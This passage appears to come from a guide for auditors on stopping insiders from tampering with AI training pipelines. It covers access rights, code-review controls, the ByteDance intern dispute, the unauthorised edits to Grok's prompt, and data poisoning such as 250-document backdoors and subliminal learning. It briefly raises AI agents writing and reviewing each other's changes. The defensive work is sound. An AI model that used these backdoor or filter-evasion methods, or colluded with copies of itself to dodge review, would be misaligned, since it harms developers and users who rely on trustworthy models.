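The auditor should count administrators who can grant themselves a right as already holding it, even though most will never misuse this power. A stronger control makes the system refuse any grant until a second administrator approves it, and the auditor can test this by asking one administrator to try to grant a right alone. The auditor then checks who can switch this rule off, since whoever owns the cloud account may be able to. Lists of accounts will not show whether an executive can order both administrators to approve a grant.

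### Permission to read, to change and to run

"Access" covers several rights, and an insider can do different harm with each.

| Right | What it allows | How an insider could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Opening code, datasets, filter settings or weights | Steal the weights, or learn what a filter misses and write poisoned data to suit |
| Change | Editing code or data; replacing or deleting checkpoints | Plant a backdoor or destroy months of work |
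| Run | Starting, stopping or resuming jobs; choosing their settings and starting checkpoint | Train from a doctored checkpoint, or stop a colleague's run |

Companies often bundle the rights to read and delete data because one broad role is simpler to manage. An engineer in Beijing deleted 89 terabytes of his company's AI models and training data to free server space for personal use, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026). A court sent him to prison and ordered damages. An engineer may well need to read that much data, but few jobs require the ability to delete it all. A waiting period before any large deletion takes effect would give colleagues time to object.

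### The ByteDance intern

A dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, also concerns which access right an insider used. In October 2024, ByteDance responded to rumours on Chinese social media by confirming that it had dismissed an intern that August for what it called malicious interference with model training. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that some posts alleged a trainee had injected code into a group of processors and caused up to $10 million in damage.

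ByteDance described claims of 8,000 affected processors and losses in the tens of millions of dollars as "seriously exaggerated". It said the interference affected a research project in its commercial technology team but not its commercial projects, online business or large models. A month later, Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, described the alleged target as infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement.

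*實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, describes the allegations in ByteDance's internal notice of 5 November. ByteDance alleged that the intern, surnamed Tian, was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and that in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to attack the project's training jobs. The article also relays a press report, which ByteDance's notice does not confirm, that Tian put destructive code into a shared model, that the training results swung up and down, and that the company's engineers could not find the cause. Training can also be erratic for innocent reasons, so a record of who could change the shared model in those weeks would have been a useful place to start.

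Tian repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading rumours about him. ByteDance then sued him in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court. TechNode reported that ByteDance sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

In October 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *挑战李飞飞*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a court had found Tian in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of the damages ByteDance had sought, and to forfeit all his wages. That finding is narrower than ByteDance's allegation, and the report does not say whether the court accepted that Tian had altered any code.

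Tian told Bloomberg that he had acted wrongly, and that he had shut down a program another intern was running to free computing power for other researchers. The Hong Kong outlet am730, in *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, reports instead that he admitted contaminating other people's training to get more computing power for himself. That account is third-hand, so it deserves less weight.

What ByteDance alleges would require permission to change code that other people's jobs used, but what Tian describes would require only permission to stop someone else's job. An audit that checked only who could edit code would therefore have missed the weakness Tian describes. Larkfield could easily fix this weakness by letting only a job's owner and the operator on duty stop the job.

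### Why protection against theft leaves tampering open

The best-known security scheme for AI developers deals mainly with theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop. The first level covers amateurs, the second professionals who make a moderate effort, the third crime syndicates and insiders, the fourth most operations by leading intelligence agencies, and the fifth a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

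Banerjee and Aarne point out that there is no equivalent framework for integrity, meaning freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. A developer can therefore truthfully claim a high level of protection for its weights while leaving its training data open to hundreds of people.

A developer can make it difficult to steal a model's weights by limiting how much data leaves its network, because the weights are so large. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes. The limit doesn't cover incoming data, so it doesn't stop an insider from poisoning the training data, which requires only a small file and no permission to read the weights. In their experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. At about four characters per token, those documents come to roughly 1.7 megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the size of the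 weights.

Some defences against theft also protect against tampering. If fewer people can reach the weights, fewer can replace a checkpoint. RAND urged developers to reduce the number of people with such access, set up insider-threat programmes and hire outsiders to simulate attacks. But secrecy can also make tampering harder to notice. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* makes compartments, in which staff see only what they need to know, the central principle for protecting research ideas. This makes sense for ideas that someone could steal in a few lines of code. If only five people at Larkfield could read its reward code, though, nobody else could notice a strange edit. Letting many people read code but few change it may protect it better against tampering.

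Banerjee and Aarne propose filling the gap with integrity protections at RAND's security levels 3, 4 and 5, through voluntary standards from NIST. Level 3 would defend against disgruntled employees and crime groups with about ten professionals and up to $1 million. Level 5 would defend against states that can spend nearly $1 billion and deploy 1,000 people over several years. The proposal lists topics such as access controls and multi-party authorisation but doesn't set tests for each level, so an auditor can't yet use it as a criterion.

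Grouping employees with crime syndicates also makes more sense for theft than for tampering. An employee may get permission to change a dataset on their first day, while a criminal group might spend its whole budget trying to get it.

### How much difference fewer people make

The benefit of cutting access depends on how often people turn malicious, which nobody knows precisely. The illustrative assumption here is that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of turning malicious in any way, including deleting data in anger. That is ten times the rate assumed earlier for planting a backdoor, a much narrower act. If people act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people turns malicious in a year is 1 − 0.999^n.

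| People who can act alone | Chance of at least one malicious person in a year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 563 | 43% |

The last row uses the number of people in Larkfield's export. The 63 people missing from Larkfield's own list add about four percentage points to the risk, twice the entire risk from a group of 20.

ByteDance's disciplinary figures provide a very rough check on the assumed rate of 1 in 1,000. IT之家's *字节跳动通报 2026 年二季度内部违规案例* (2026) reports that the company dismissed 114 employees in mainland China for serious violations in the second quarter of 2026 and referred eight of them to the authorities for suspected crimes. If we assume a round 100,000 employees there, eight referrals a quarter would be about one employee in 3,000 each year. The referrals cover all suspected crimes, most of them probably unrelated to training, and exclude anyone the company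 did not catch. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may therefore well be too high for tampering, but it is not absurd.

The assumption that people act independently is more troublesome, because a round of dismissals or a bitter argument over a military contract can anger many people at once. Suppose, as an extreme case, that nobody turns malicious in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth year each person has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. The average rate is still 1 in 1,000 per person per year, but the chance of at least one malicious person among 500 in a given year falls from 39% to about 10%. However, in years with at least one malicious person, the chance that there is another, and so a possible accomplice, rises from about 23% under independence to 97%. That would weaken any control that depends on two people not colluding.

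The formula also assumes that each of the remaining 20 people poses the same risk as before. A foreign intelligence service that once had 500 possible recruits would now concentrate on 20, so the risk from each of them could rise. But Larkfield could vet and support 20 people far more carefully than 500, which would tend to lower that risk. Cutting access almost certainly helps, but if the main worry is a determined state, it helps by less than the fall from 39% to 2% suggests.

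### What developers disclose

Developers' public descriptions of access controls concentrate on the weights. In June 2024 OpenAI described an internal service, AccessManager, which sends each access request to designated approvers. OpenAI required more than one person to approve access to storage containing model weights, and permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set time unless renewed. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it reported that it required two people to authorise access to weights, managed changes more strictly and limited what software could run on staff computers.

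Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not require protection against "sophisticated insiders", a group that included people who had persistent access to systems that process weights or could request more access. It also excluded insiders whom a state had compromised. These insiders have the best opportunity to tamper with a model. Anthropic stated the exclusions openly, which is more useful to an auditor than a vague promise of protection from insiders. But compliance with that version of ASL-3 would have been little evidence that the company could stop a determined engineer on the training team.

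Practice may also lag behind these descriptions elsewhere in the industry. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers' own laptops sometimes still hold weights, but expected this to become less common. Data-centre logs would not record changes to a copy on a laptop, so the auditor should check whether the training system accepts checkpoints from laptops.

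Access that expires protects well against forgotten accounts and stolen passwords, because most accounts hold no special rights on most days. But an insider with a plausible reason can ask for access again. The auditor should therefore find out how often approvers refuse requests, and whether they check afterwards that the person did what the request described. If approvers granted all 3,000 requests in a year within a minute each, the approval step was probably little more than a formality.

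Insider-threat programmes typically combine background checks, monitoring of unusual activity and a confidential way to report concerns. An auditor can ask whether the monitoring covers changes to training data or only large downloads, since monitoring designed to detect theft might not cover small uploads.

### The cost of narrower access

Restrictions slow research. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of the measures they recommend carry a significant "productivity tax", which keeps companies from adopting them. They also say that dividing work on data filters among separate teams could make the filters worse, and would concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system.

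Larkfield can estimate how much staff time access requests would take. If 480 people each made two requests a week for 48 weeks, and each request took 15 minutes of somebody's time, the requests would take 11,520 hours a year, roughly the work of six full-time employees. The delays could do more harm, because a researcher who waits until morning for approval may lose a night of computing.

Much of this is avoidable, because few researchers need to be able to act alone. All 500 could still write and propose changes to the training code, but the repository would reject any change that lacked approval. Larkfield would also have to close the emergency route that lets anyone merge a repair alone. Perhaps 20 administrators would still have the technical means to bypass the approval rule. These changes would cut the number of people with solo access from more than 500 to about 20 without taking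 anyone off their project.

Access can also narrow by stage. Researchers might have broad rights over small experiments with copies of the data, fewer rights once a run could contribute to a released model, and almost none over a finished checkpoint awaiting release. Larkfield should not put an experiment's checkpoint straight into a product, but it could repeat the experiment under the strict rules, using reviewed code, recorded data and a controlled starting checkpoint. Repeating a small run is practical, but repeating a three-month run is not, so any run that would be impractical to repeat should follow the strict rules from its first day.

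## Testing the review of changes to code, settings and data

If Larkfield lets 500 engineers propose changes but puts only reviewed ones into effect, its defence against a lone insider depends mostly on the review. The auditor has to find out whether every change was reviewed, whether the version that ran was the one approved, and whether the reviewer would have noticed anything wrong. With good records, the auditor can largely answer the first two questions. It is much harder to test how well reviewers detect harm, and nobody can read everything they approve when the datasets are large.

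### One change, from request to training run

Auditors can start with a walkthrough of a single change. Suppose a Larkfield engineer wants to loosen a filter for low-quality documents because it is removing too much good text. Each step in making that change should leave evidence.

| Step | Evidence | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A ticket giving the reason | Whether anyone besides the author confirmed the problem |
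| Author | Login record and signature on the change | Whether the account belongs to one identifiable person |
| Reviewer | Name, comments and time of each action | Who chose the reviewer, and whether the reviewer understands filters |
| Tests | Results, with the hash of the version tested | Whether the author weakened the tests in the same change |
| Approval | Time, and the hash of the approved version | Whether approval came before the merge |
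| Merge | The repository's own log | Whether the merged hash matches the approved one |
| Run | Job record listing the code, settings and data loaded | Whether the job used the merged version |

A control can fail even when there is evidence for every step. Suppose the reviewer approves the filter change at 14:05, the author adds a small correction at 14:20, and the repository accepts the result at 14:22. The log shows an author, a reviewer and an approval, but nobody reviewed the last edit. Most engineers who do this are fixing a typing error, but an insider could add a malicious change in the same way. The auditor therefore has to compare the hashes of the approved and accepted versions, not just check for a name in the approval field.

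The last step can also fail. If the program accepts settings typed in at launch, the merged file might set the filter's threshold at 0.4 while the job record shows 0.2. The reviewers would then have checked a threshold that the run never used.

A script can compare the hashes and times for all 50,000 of the year's changes, so the auditor can spend time on questions that need judgement, such as whether the reviewer's comments show any understanding of the change. The auditor should also trace the code that some training jobs loaded back to an approval.

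### Making the system refuse unreviewed code

A written rule that engineers must get approval for changes works only if they follow it. Larkfield can enforce the rule by setting the repository to reject any merge without an approval, but an engineer might still start a training job from a private copy of the code. Larkfield therefore also needs a control that blocks unapproved code when a job starts.

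Google built such a barrier for its own services, called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg is the system that assigns programs to Google's machines. Google (2019) first described BAB publicly as a protection for users' data against insiders and stolen employee accounts. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains BAB's steps.

An engineer other than the author must approve a change to the code. A build system, isolated from the employees who use it, then turns the source code into a runnable program and signs a certificate recording the sources, the build settings and the hashes of the result. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against a policy for that service. If the job passes, the controller gives it the credentials to reach data and other services. If not, the job gets no credentials and doesn't start, even if the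 person submitting it has permission to run jobs. By default, settings supplied at launch must go through the same review as code, which would have caught Larkfield's altered threshold. Changes to the policy also need review.

Larkfield could apply the same check before it issues the credentials that let a job read the final dataset and write official checkpoints.

A developer who uses BAB's emergency override must give a reason, and the system logs the job, keeps a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. That is far better than Larkfield's arrangement, where anyone can declare an emergency and nobody has to review it afterwards. But it still lets one person run unreviewed code, and in training the consequences last longer. Google can fix a web service by replacing a bad program with the old one, but restoring the old training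 code doesn't undo the changes that six hours of training with a bad repair made to the weights. Larkfield should therefore hold back every checkpoint saved after an emergency repair until a second person has reviewed the repair, and return to the last checkpoint from before the repair if that person rejects it.

Google allows exceptions to BAB. Services without access to sensitive data may follow a looser policy or switch BAB off, and some others can opt out of blocking if they justify it. Google also writes that human review before deployment does not suit a few kinds of work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code". It uses alternative controls for these but does not describe them. A company's use of BAB is therefore poor evidence that it reviews its training code. The auditor should ask which policy applies to each training job and what controls replace review for any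 exempt job.

BAB's main advantage for an audit is that it checks every job automatically. Google used it to automate many checks that its staff had done by hand on the financial systems covered by Sarbanes-Oxley. If a training pipeline has this kind of automatic check, the auditor can concentrate on whether it was always on and who could bypass it.

Google put BAB's key concepts into an open specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which other organisations can adopt. SLSA's *Source* track has four levels for how an organisation manages its code.

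| Source level | Main requirement | Effect on a lone insider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep code in a version control system | Very little |
| 2 | Preserve the full history, with a record made at the time of who changed what | Makes the change traceable afterwards |
| 3 | Have the system enforce the organisation's own rules on protected branches | Depends on what the rules are |
| 4 | Require two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch | Prevents an openly unilateral change |

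At level 4, the approval has to cover the final version, so Larkfield's 14:20 correction would need another review. Approval for one branch does not carry over to another, where a branch is a separate line of versions within a repository, such as the main one or one for experiments.

SLSA has a separate track that grades how an organisation builds programs from code. It describes the benefit of build level 1 partly as "mistake prevention" and that of level 3 as strong protection against tampering. The two tracks are independent, so a developer could reach the top build level with code that nobody had reviewed. The auditor therefore needs to know the developer's level on each track.

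SLSA also allows an organisation to claim a control only from the first version made after it switched the control on, and after any lapse that period starts again. The auditor should therefore ask for the history of the approval setting, as with access rights.

A developer can meet level 4 and still leave gaps. It chooses which branches to protect, and SLSA gives an example that leaves out experimental branches. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but if a training job for a released model can load code from an experimental branch, code can reach that model without the required review. The specification also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", meaning an automated program whose identity and code no single person can influence. The auditor should list these exemptions and try to show, for each one, that a single person can influence the program's identity or code,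 especially if the robot is an AI agent that writes code.

Larkfield can let the auditor test the barriers by trying to merge a harmless change without approval, merge one edited after approval, start an official run from unmerged code, and start one with an unreviewed setting. All four attempts should fail. A single success shows a design flaw, regardless of the compliance rate for the year.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

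In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed unauthorised changes for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok. Both changes were to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. The system prompt is a deployment setting, and changing it doesn't alter the model's weights, but the two incidents are rare public examples of a developer admitting that its review of changes failed.

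The first case came to light in February, when users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that Musk had not been involved and that xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working, because users could read the prompt. In audit terms, a detective control had worked, but only because outsiders noticed the problem, and no control had prevented an employee from changing a public product's instructions on their own.

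In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI traced this to an unauthorised change in the early hours of 14 May. This time, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company acknowledged that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompts. A review process that an employee can bypass depends partly on employees choosing to follow it. xAI did not disclose who made the change or how, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out, so outsiders can't tell whether the employee had too much access, used an emergency route or found some other gap.

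xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to respond to bad answers around the clock. Of these, only the additional checks would stop an insider in advance. They are also the one remedy that the public cannot verify, though an auditor could test them in a few minutes by trying to change a prompt alone.

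Publishing system prompts has turned out to be a partial control. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic content, and xAI said a code update had accidentally brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI did not describe this change as unauthorised. The software developer Simon Willison found that a sentence xAI quoted from the offending prompt was missing from the company's published prompt history. He blamed the manual publishing process and suggested automating it. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was still regularly releasing its prompts, and gave Google DeepMind and Meta no credit for any such disclosure. A published prompt is useful evidence only if the system that serves the model takes its instructions from the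 published file, or at least checks that they match.

A complete history of prompts would not explain all of Grok's behaviour. The Decoder reported that by April 2025 Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The site suggested further training or adjustments to the output as possible causes. An auditor who saw such a change would look for changes to weights, filters and serving code over the same period, each of which needs its own approval.

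### How often reviewers catch deliberate harm

Requiring two people for a change does not remove every threat. An earlier SLSA draft, *Source integrity threats*, put three outside its scope: two trusted people who collude, a reviewer tricked by a change that looks harmless, and a reviewer who approves without reading. Collusion depends on who can act together, but the other two threats depend on the quality of the review, and the evidence on review quality is not encouraging.

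Controlled experiments have mostly used accidental flaws. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, the average was between two and three, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. These developers knew they were looking for security problems, whereas most reviewers of everyday changes are not thinking about security. Braz and colleagues tested how much that matters in *Less Is More*, a 2022 online experiment with 150 participants. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, and adding a checklist brought no significant further gain. This suggests that Larkfield could improve its reviews with little effort by telling reviewers of filters,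 reward code and checkpoint tools to consider how a colleague could misuse the change.

Evidence on how well review catches deliberate harm is scarcer. In the "hypocrite commits" case, a researcher tried to get vulnerabilities into Linux by submitting flawed changes to its maintainers. According to SLSA, two-person review caught most of the vulnerabilities but not all. Those maintainers were experts reviewing an outsider's changes, and an employee's colleagues are likely to review their changes less sceptically.

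A catch rate that is high enough for honest mistakes can be too low for a malicious insider, who can try again. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful changes, they cut the damage from honest mistakes by about nine-tenths. But an insider who submits five harmful changes has a 41% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9^5), assuming each attempt is independent and reviewers take each rejected change for a mistake. If reviewers catch only half, the chance is 97%. The response to a rejection therefore matters nearly as much as the catch rate. Larkfield should require reviewers to report any rejected change that would have weakened a control, and someone outside the team should then check the engineer's other recent changes. Most of these inquiries will find an honest mistake, so Larkfield must not treat every careless engineer as a suspect.

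The attacker in the xz compromise of 2024 had first become a trusted member of the project. xz is compression software included in most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer maintained it. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted useful work, while other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, pressed the maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan gained the authority to approve changes and publish releases, and in early 2024 published versions containing a backdoor that could have given whoever planted it control of many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor that March because remote logins were taking about half a second too long. Most stable Linux systems had not yet adopted the affected versions.

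Review failed here mainly because Jia Tan, whose changes needed review, had become a reviewer. Requiring approval from two trusted people would have left the decision to Jia Tan and one overworked volunteer. Better build controls might have helped more, since part of the malicious code was in the package that users downloaded but not in the public repository. A BAB-style system that builds only from reviewed source would have left that part out, but other parts were in the repository, where nobody had noticed them.

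Developers inside companies also review code less strictly when they trust the person who wrote it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. One said he used to review less rigorously when he knew that the author usually wrote working code. This is sensible when the aim is to find mistakes, since good engineers make fewer of them, but it is a poor defence against an insider with a long record of good work. For changes to filters, reward functions and checkpoint tools, the depth of review should depend on what the change could do, not on who wrote it.

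AI reviewers could help, since they don't get tired and have no friends on the team. In Newman and colleagues' survey of the same company, 78% of respondents thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% that it had made it worse. These are opinions, mostly about ordinary faults. The researchers also recommend that authors put a change through repeated AI review before submitting it to a colleague. That should catch many mistakes, but it also lets an insider practice getting past the reviewer in private, as many times as they like. Larkfield could keep the benefit by using one AI reviewer for drafts and another, which authors cannot consult, for the final version.

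The auditor can measure reviewers directly by planting faults, which are harmless bad changes that senior management has agreed to in advance. If Larkfield's reviewers catch 12 of 20, the auditor learns more about its reviews than they could from a year of approval records. The planted changes should go through the usual route under the names of respected engineers who have consented, because reviewers would look unusually closely at a change from an unfamiliar account. If reviewers miss a planted change, another barrier must keep it out of real training runs.

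### Data that nobody can read in full

A reviewer can read a 40-line change to a filter, but not the whole dataset that the filter produces. Ten trillion tokens is roughly 7.5 trillion words of English, which would take a person about 250,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. When someone at Larkfield approves a pretraining dataset, they are in practice approving its source, the filter and the script that processed it.

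Reading a random sample of documents is unlikely to catch a small attack. If an insider added 250 poisoned documents, the number that sufficed in published experiments, to Larkfield's filtered delivery of 8.8 million, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 3% chance of including at least one. Larkfield would have to read about 105,000 documents for a 95% chance, and the reader would still have to recognise the poisoned document as harmful.

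Post-training data are easier to review. One person could read 20,000 conversations at two minutes each in about four months, and a team could do it in a few weeks. Sampling also works better if the attack needs a larger share of the data. When 3% of the conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned conversation. Larkfield has little excuse not to have people read much of the data that most directly shapes the model's behaviour.

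But some harmful data look harmless even to a careful reader. In research on subliminal learning, a model with a particular trait wrote text unrelated to it, and a second model trained on that text acquired the trait. Banerjee and Aarne note that this works only if both models derive from the same base model. They also cite later work, Phantom Transfer, in which poisoned datasets got past defences even when the defender knew exactly what the attack was targeting. They know of no technique that detects either kind of attack. An approval based on reading the data therefore can't rule out this kind of harm.

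The best available defense is to control where the data come from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and collection time of pretraining data, and the model that generated each sample of synthetic data. Since subliminal learning depends on a shared base model, Larkfield can use that record to identify which datasets need special caution. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note by its own description, suggests particular care with data generated partway through a training run, when an insider might have access to the model being trained. Larkfield would add such data only if it had tracked and vetted their origin.

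These rules are much easier to audit than the data themselves. The auditor can choose a dataset and ask who supplied it, which model and checkpoint generated it, and who approved its use. The auditor can also submit a harmless test file without this information, which a sound system will reject. Larkfield should limit who can add a new supplier, because an insider who can approve a contractor can bring in data without touching the repository. Banerjee and Aarne want contractors who sell data to provide records of everyone who handled it, but they say methods for giving credible assurance still need research.

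Provenance rules can fail because an accurate record can point to a bad source. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which gave users a way around the model's safeguards. A perfect record would have named the repositories, and a reviewer might well have approved public code as a source. So the rules work best against an insider who adds an untracked file and less well against one who can write to an approved source. Larkfield has to rely on its filters against outsiders like Pliny.

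A stricter filter removes more poisoned text but also more good text, which makes the model worse, so engineers have a legitimate reason to loosen it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each update to a filter, and that the developer regularly plant samples the filter should catch. Suppose Larkfield plants 1,000 such samples and the filter normally catches 990. If it catches 700 after an update, either the update has a fault or somebody weakened the filter on purpose, and Larkfield should keep the data out of training runs until it knows which. A separate team should hold the samples, since an engineer who knows them could make the filter catch them but miss other poisoned text.

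Forethought, like Banerjee and Aarne, also favours restricting knowledge of how the filters work, so that an attacker cannot practise against them. But this leaves fewer people able to spot a suspicious edit. Larkfield could compromise by giving a few reviewers outside the data team full access to the filter code and denying it to anyone who writes or buys training data.

All this assumes that the developer tracks its data. In January 2026 Forethought guessed that frontier companies were relying on audits of the trained model, without tamper-proof tracking of the training data or reliable protection against someone swapping a deployed model for another. An auditor should be ready to find that the records needed for a data review do not exist.

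### Review load as AI writes more of the code

Each Larkfield reviewer approves an average of two changes per working day. If a careful review takes half an hour, that is an hour of reviewing a day, which most engineers could manage. But a few popular reviewers often do most of the reviews, so the average may hide a problem. If ten of them handled half the changes, each would have ten a day, or five hours of reviewing.

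AI tools are changing how much there is to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change, or set of changes, reviewed as a unit. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

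| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Load per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company handled most of the new work by giving it to AI reviewers or approving it without comment. Late in the period, it also began approving some changes automatically.

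If Larkfield followed the same path, it would have 155,000 changes a year and 150 reviewers, or about four changes a day for each reviewer. If people reviewed 68% of them, about 49,600 changes a year would go in without a second person looking at them. That is almost as many as Larkfield's total output today and about a thousand times its current 50 exceptions. Larkfield's rule forbids this, but the company in the study shows how quickly practice can shift when managers reward output.

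He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. They warn that these measures miss many defects. The measures are even weaker evidence about insiders, because engineers reverse changes that break something, which a well-made backdoor would not do. The study also covers only one company, which makes business software rather than AI models and has unusually generous access to AI tools.

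Newman and colleagues found similar strain among reviewers elsewhere when they surveyed 2,590 developers in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews than before AI-assisted writing, and 22% found it easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. More respondents also reported an increase than a decrease in authors who could not explain their own changes. This matters for security because asking the author why a line is there is one of the better ways to test a suspicious change, and "the AI wrote it" is now a plausible answer whether or not the engineer is honest.

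Developers who used AI to review reported, if anything, slightly more difficulty handling the volume, perhaps because people with heavy loads are more likely to turn to AI. The survey relies on self-reports, and only about 9% of those invited responded.

Researchers disagree about how much review work each AI-written change creates. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. saw no increase in rounds at their company, though AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, so averages for reviewed changes may make the process look better than it is.

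To judge whether the control operated, an auditor can check how long each reviewer spent relative to the size of the change, what share of large changes were approved without comment, and how many reviews the busiest reviewers handled. The number of approvals is a poor measure by comparison. If someone approved a 1,000-line change to reward code in 90 seconds, the auditor should ask them about it. None of these signs proves a failure, since a spelling correction needs no comment and a reviewer may have discussed a large change in person, but they help the auditor choose which reviews to examine. An insider could also make a review look careful by leaving the page open for an hour and writing a bland comment.

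He and colleagues advise companies to plan reviewing capacity as carefully as they plan output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. For an audited training run, Larkfield can exempt only changes that cannot affect the weights or the release decision, which are about a fifth of its 155,000 changes. A person would still need to approve the other 124,000, or about five a day for each of its 100 current reviewers. At half an hour per change, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on approvals.

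Larkfield could train more reviewers, use AI to remove simple faults before a person looks, or limit how many changes enter an audited run. If it limits each reviewer to four careful reviews a day, its 100 reviewers can approve 100,000 changes a year, and the other 24,000 have to wait or be dropped. Managers will see this as wasting the speed they paid for. But if more changes are merged than reviewers can read, the approval requirement will give less and less protection, even though the logs will still show an approval for every change.

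## Testing whether one person, an executive or an AI agent can act alone

An approval in the repository's log shows that two accounts took part in a change, but the accounts may not belong to two independent people. One administrator might control both, the author and reviewer might be colluding, or an executive might have told both what to do. If AI agents wrote and reviewed the change, the accounts might belong to copies of the same model. The auditor has to find out who or what is behind each account.

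### Which duties one person must not combine

Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can make, approve, run and conceal a change. For a training pipeline, the auditor can start with six duties: writing a change to code, data or settings; approving it; running the training job; evaluating the model; releasing it; and administering the logs, including the power to delete them. These form 15 pairs, and the table gives a workable rule for each. "Barrier" means one person may hold both duties if a technical control stops them from completing the act alone.

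| | Approve | Run | Evaluate | Release | Administer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Never | Barrier | Never | Barrier | Never |
| Approve | – | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Never |
| Run | – | – | Barrier | Barrier | Never |
| Evaluate | – | – | – | Never | Never |
| Release | – | – | – | – | Never |

All five pairs that include the logs are forbidden, because someone with both duties could act and then delete the record the auditor would test. A person who both writes changes and evaluates the model could alter the test that would have exposed one of their own changes. A person who both evaluates and releases the model could lower the pass mark and release it immediately.

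Researchers have good reasons to run their own code, and they can do so safely if the job scheduler accepts only approved code and settings. The person who ran the training can also release the model if the release system accepts only the exact checkpoint that someone else tested. The allowed pairs of duties all include approving someone else's change, so a second person has already taken part.

Three people are enough to follow these rules, though small research teams often say they have too few. One person writes and runs the code and handles releases, another approves and evaluates the work, and the third keeps the logs. This arrangement stops an insider acting alone, but the first two could plant and release a backdoor together, so a team this small should borrow an evaluator from outside.

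### Finding the forbidden pairs in account data

The auditor assigns each right in the account export to one of the six duties, then uses HR's staff numbers to merge each person's accounts. A simple query then lists everyone who holds a forbidden pair of duties.

The pair of writing and approving needs different treatment because the rule applies to each change separately. All 100 of Larkfield's reviewers also write code, which is normal. The auditor needs to check whether the repository refuses an author's approval of their own change, and can test this directly.

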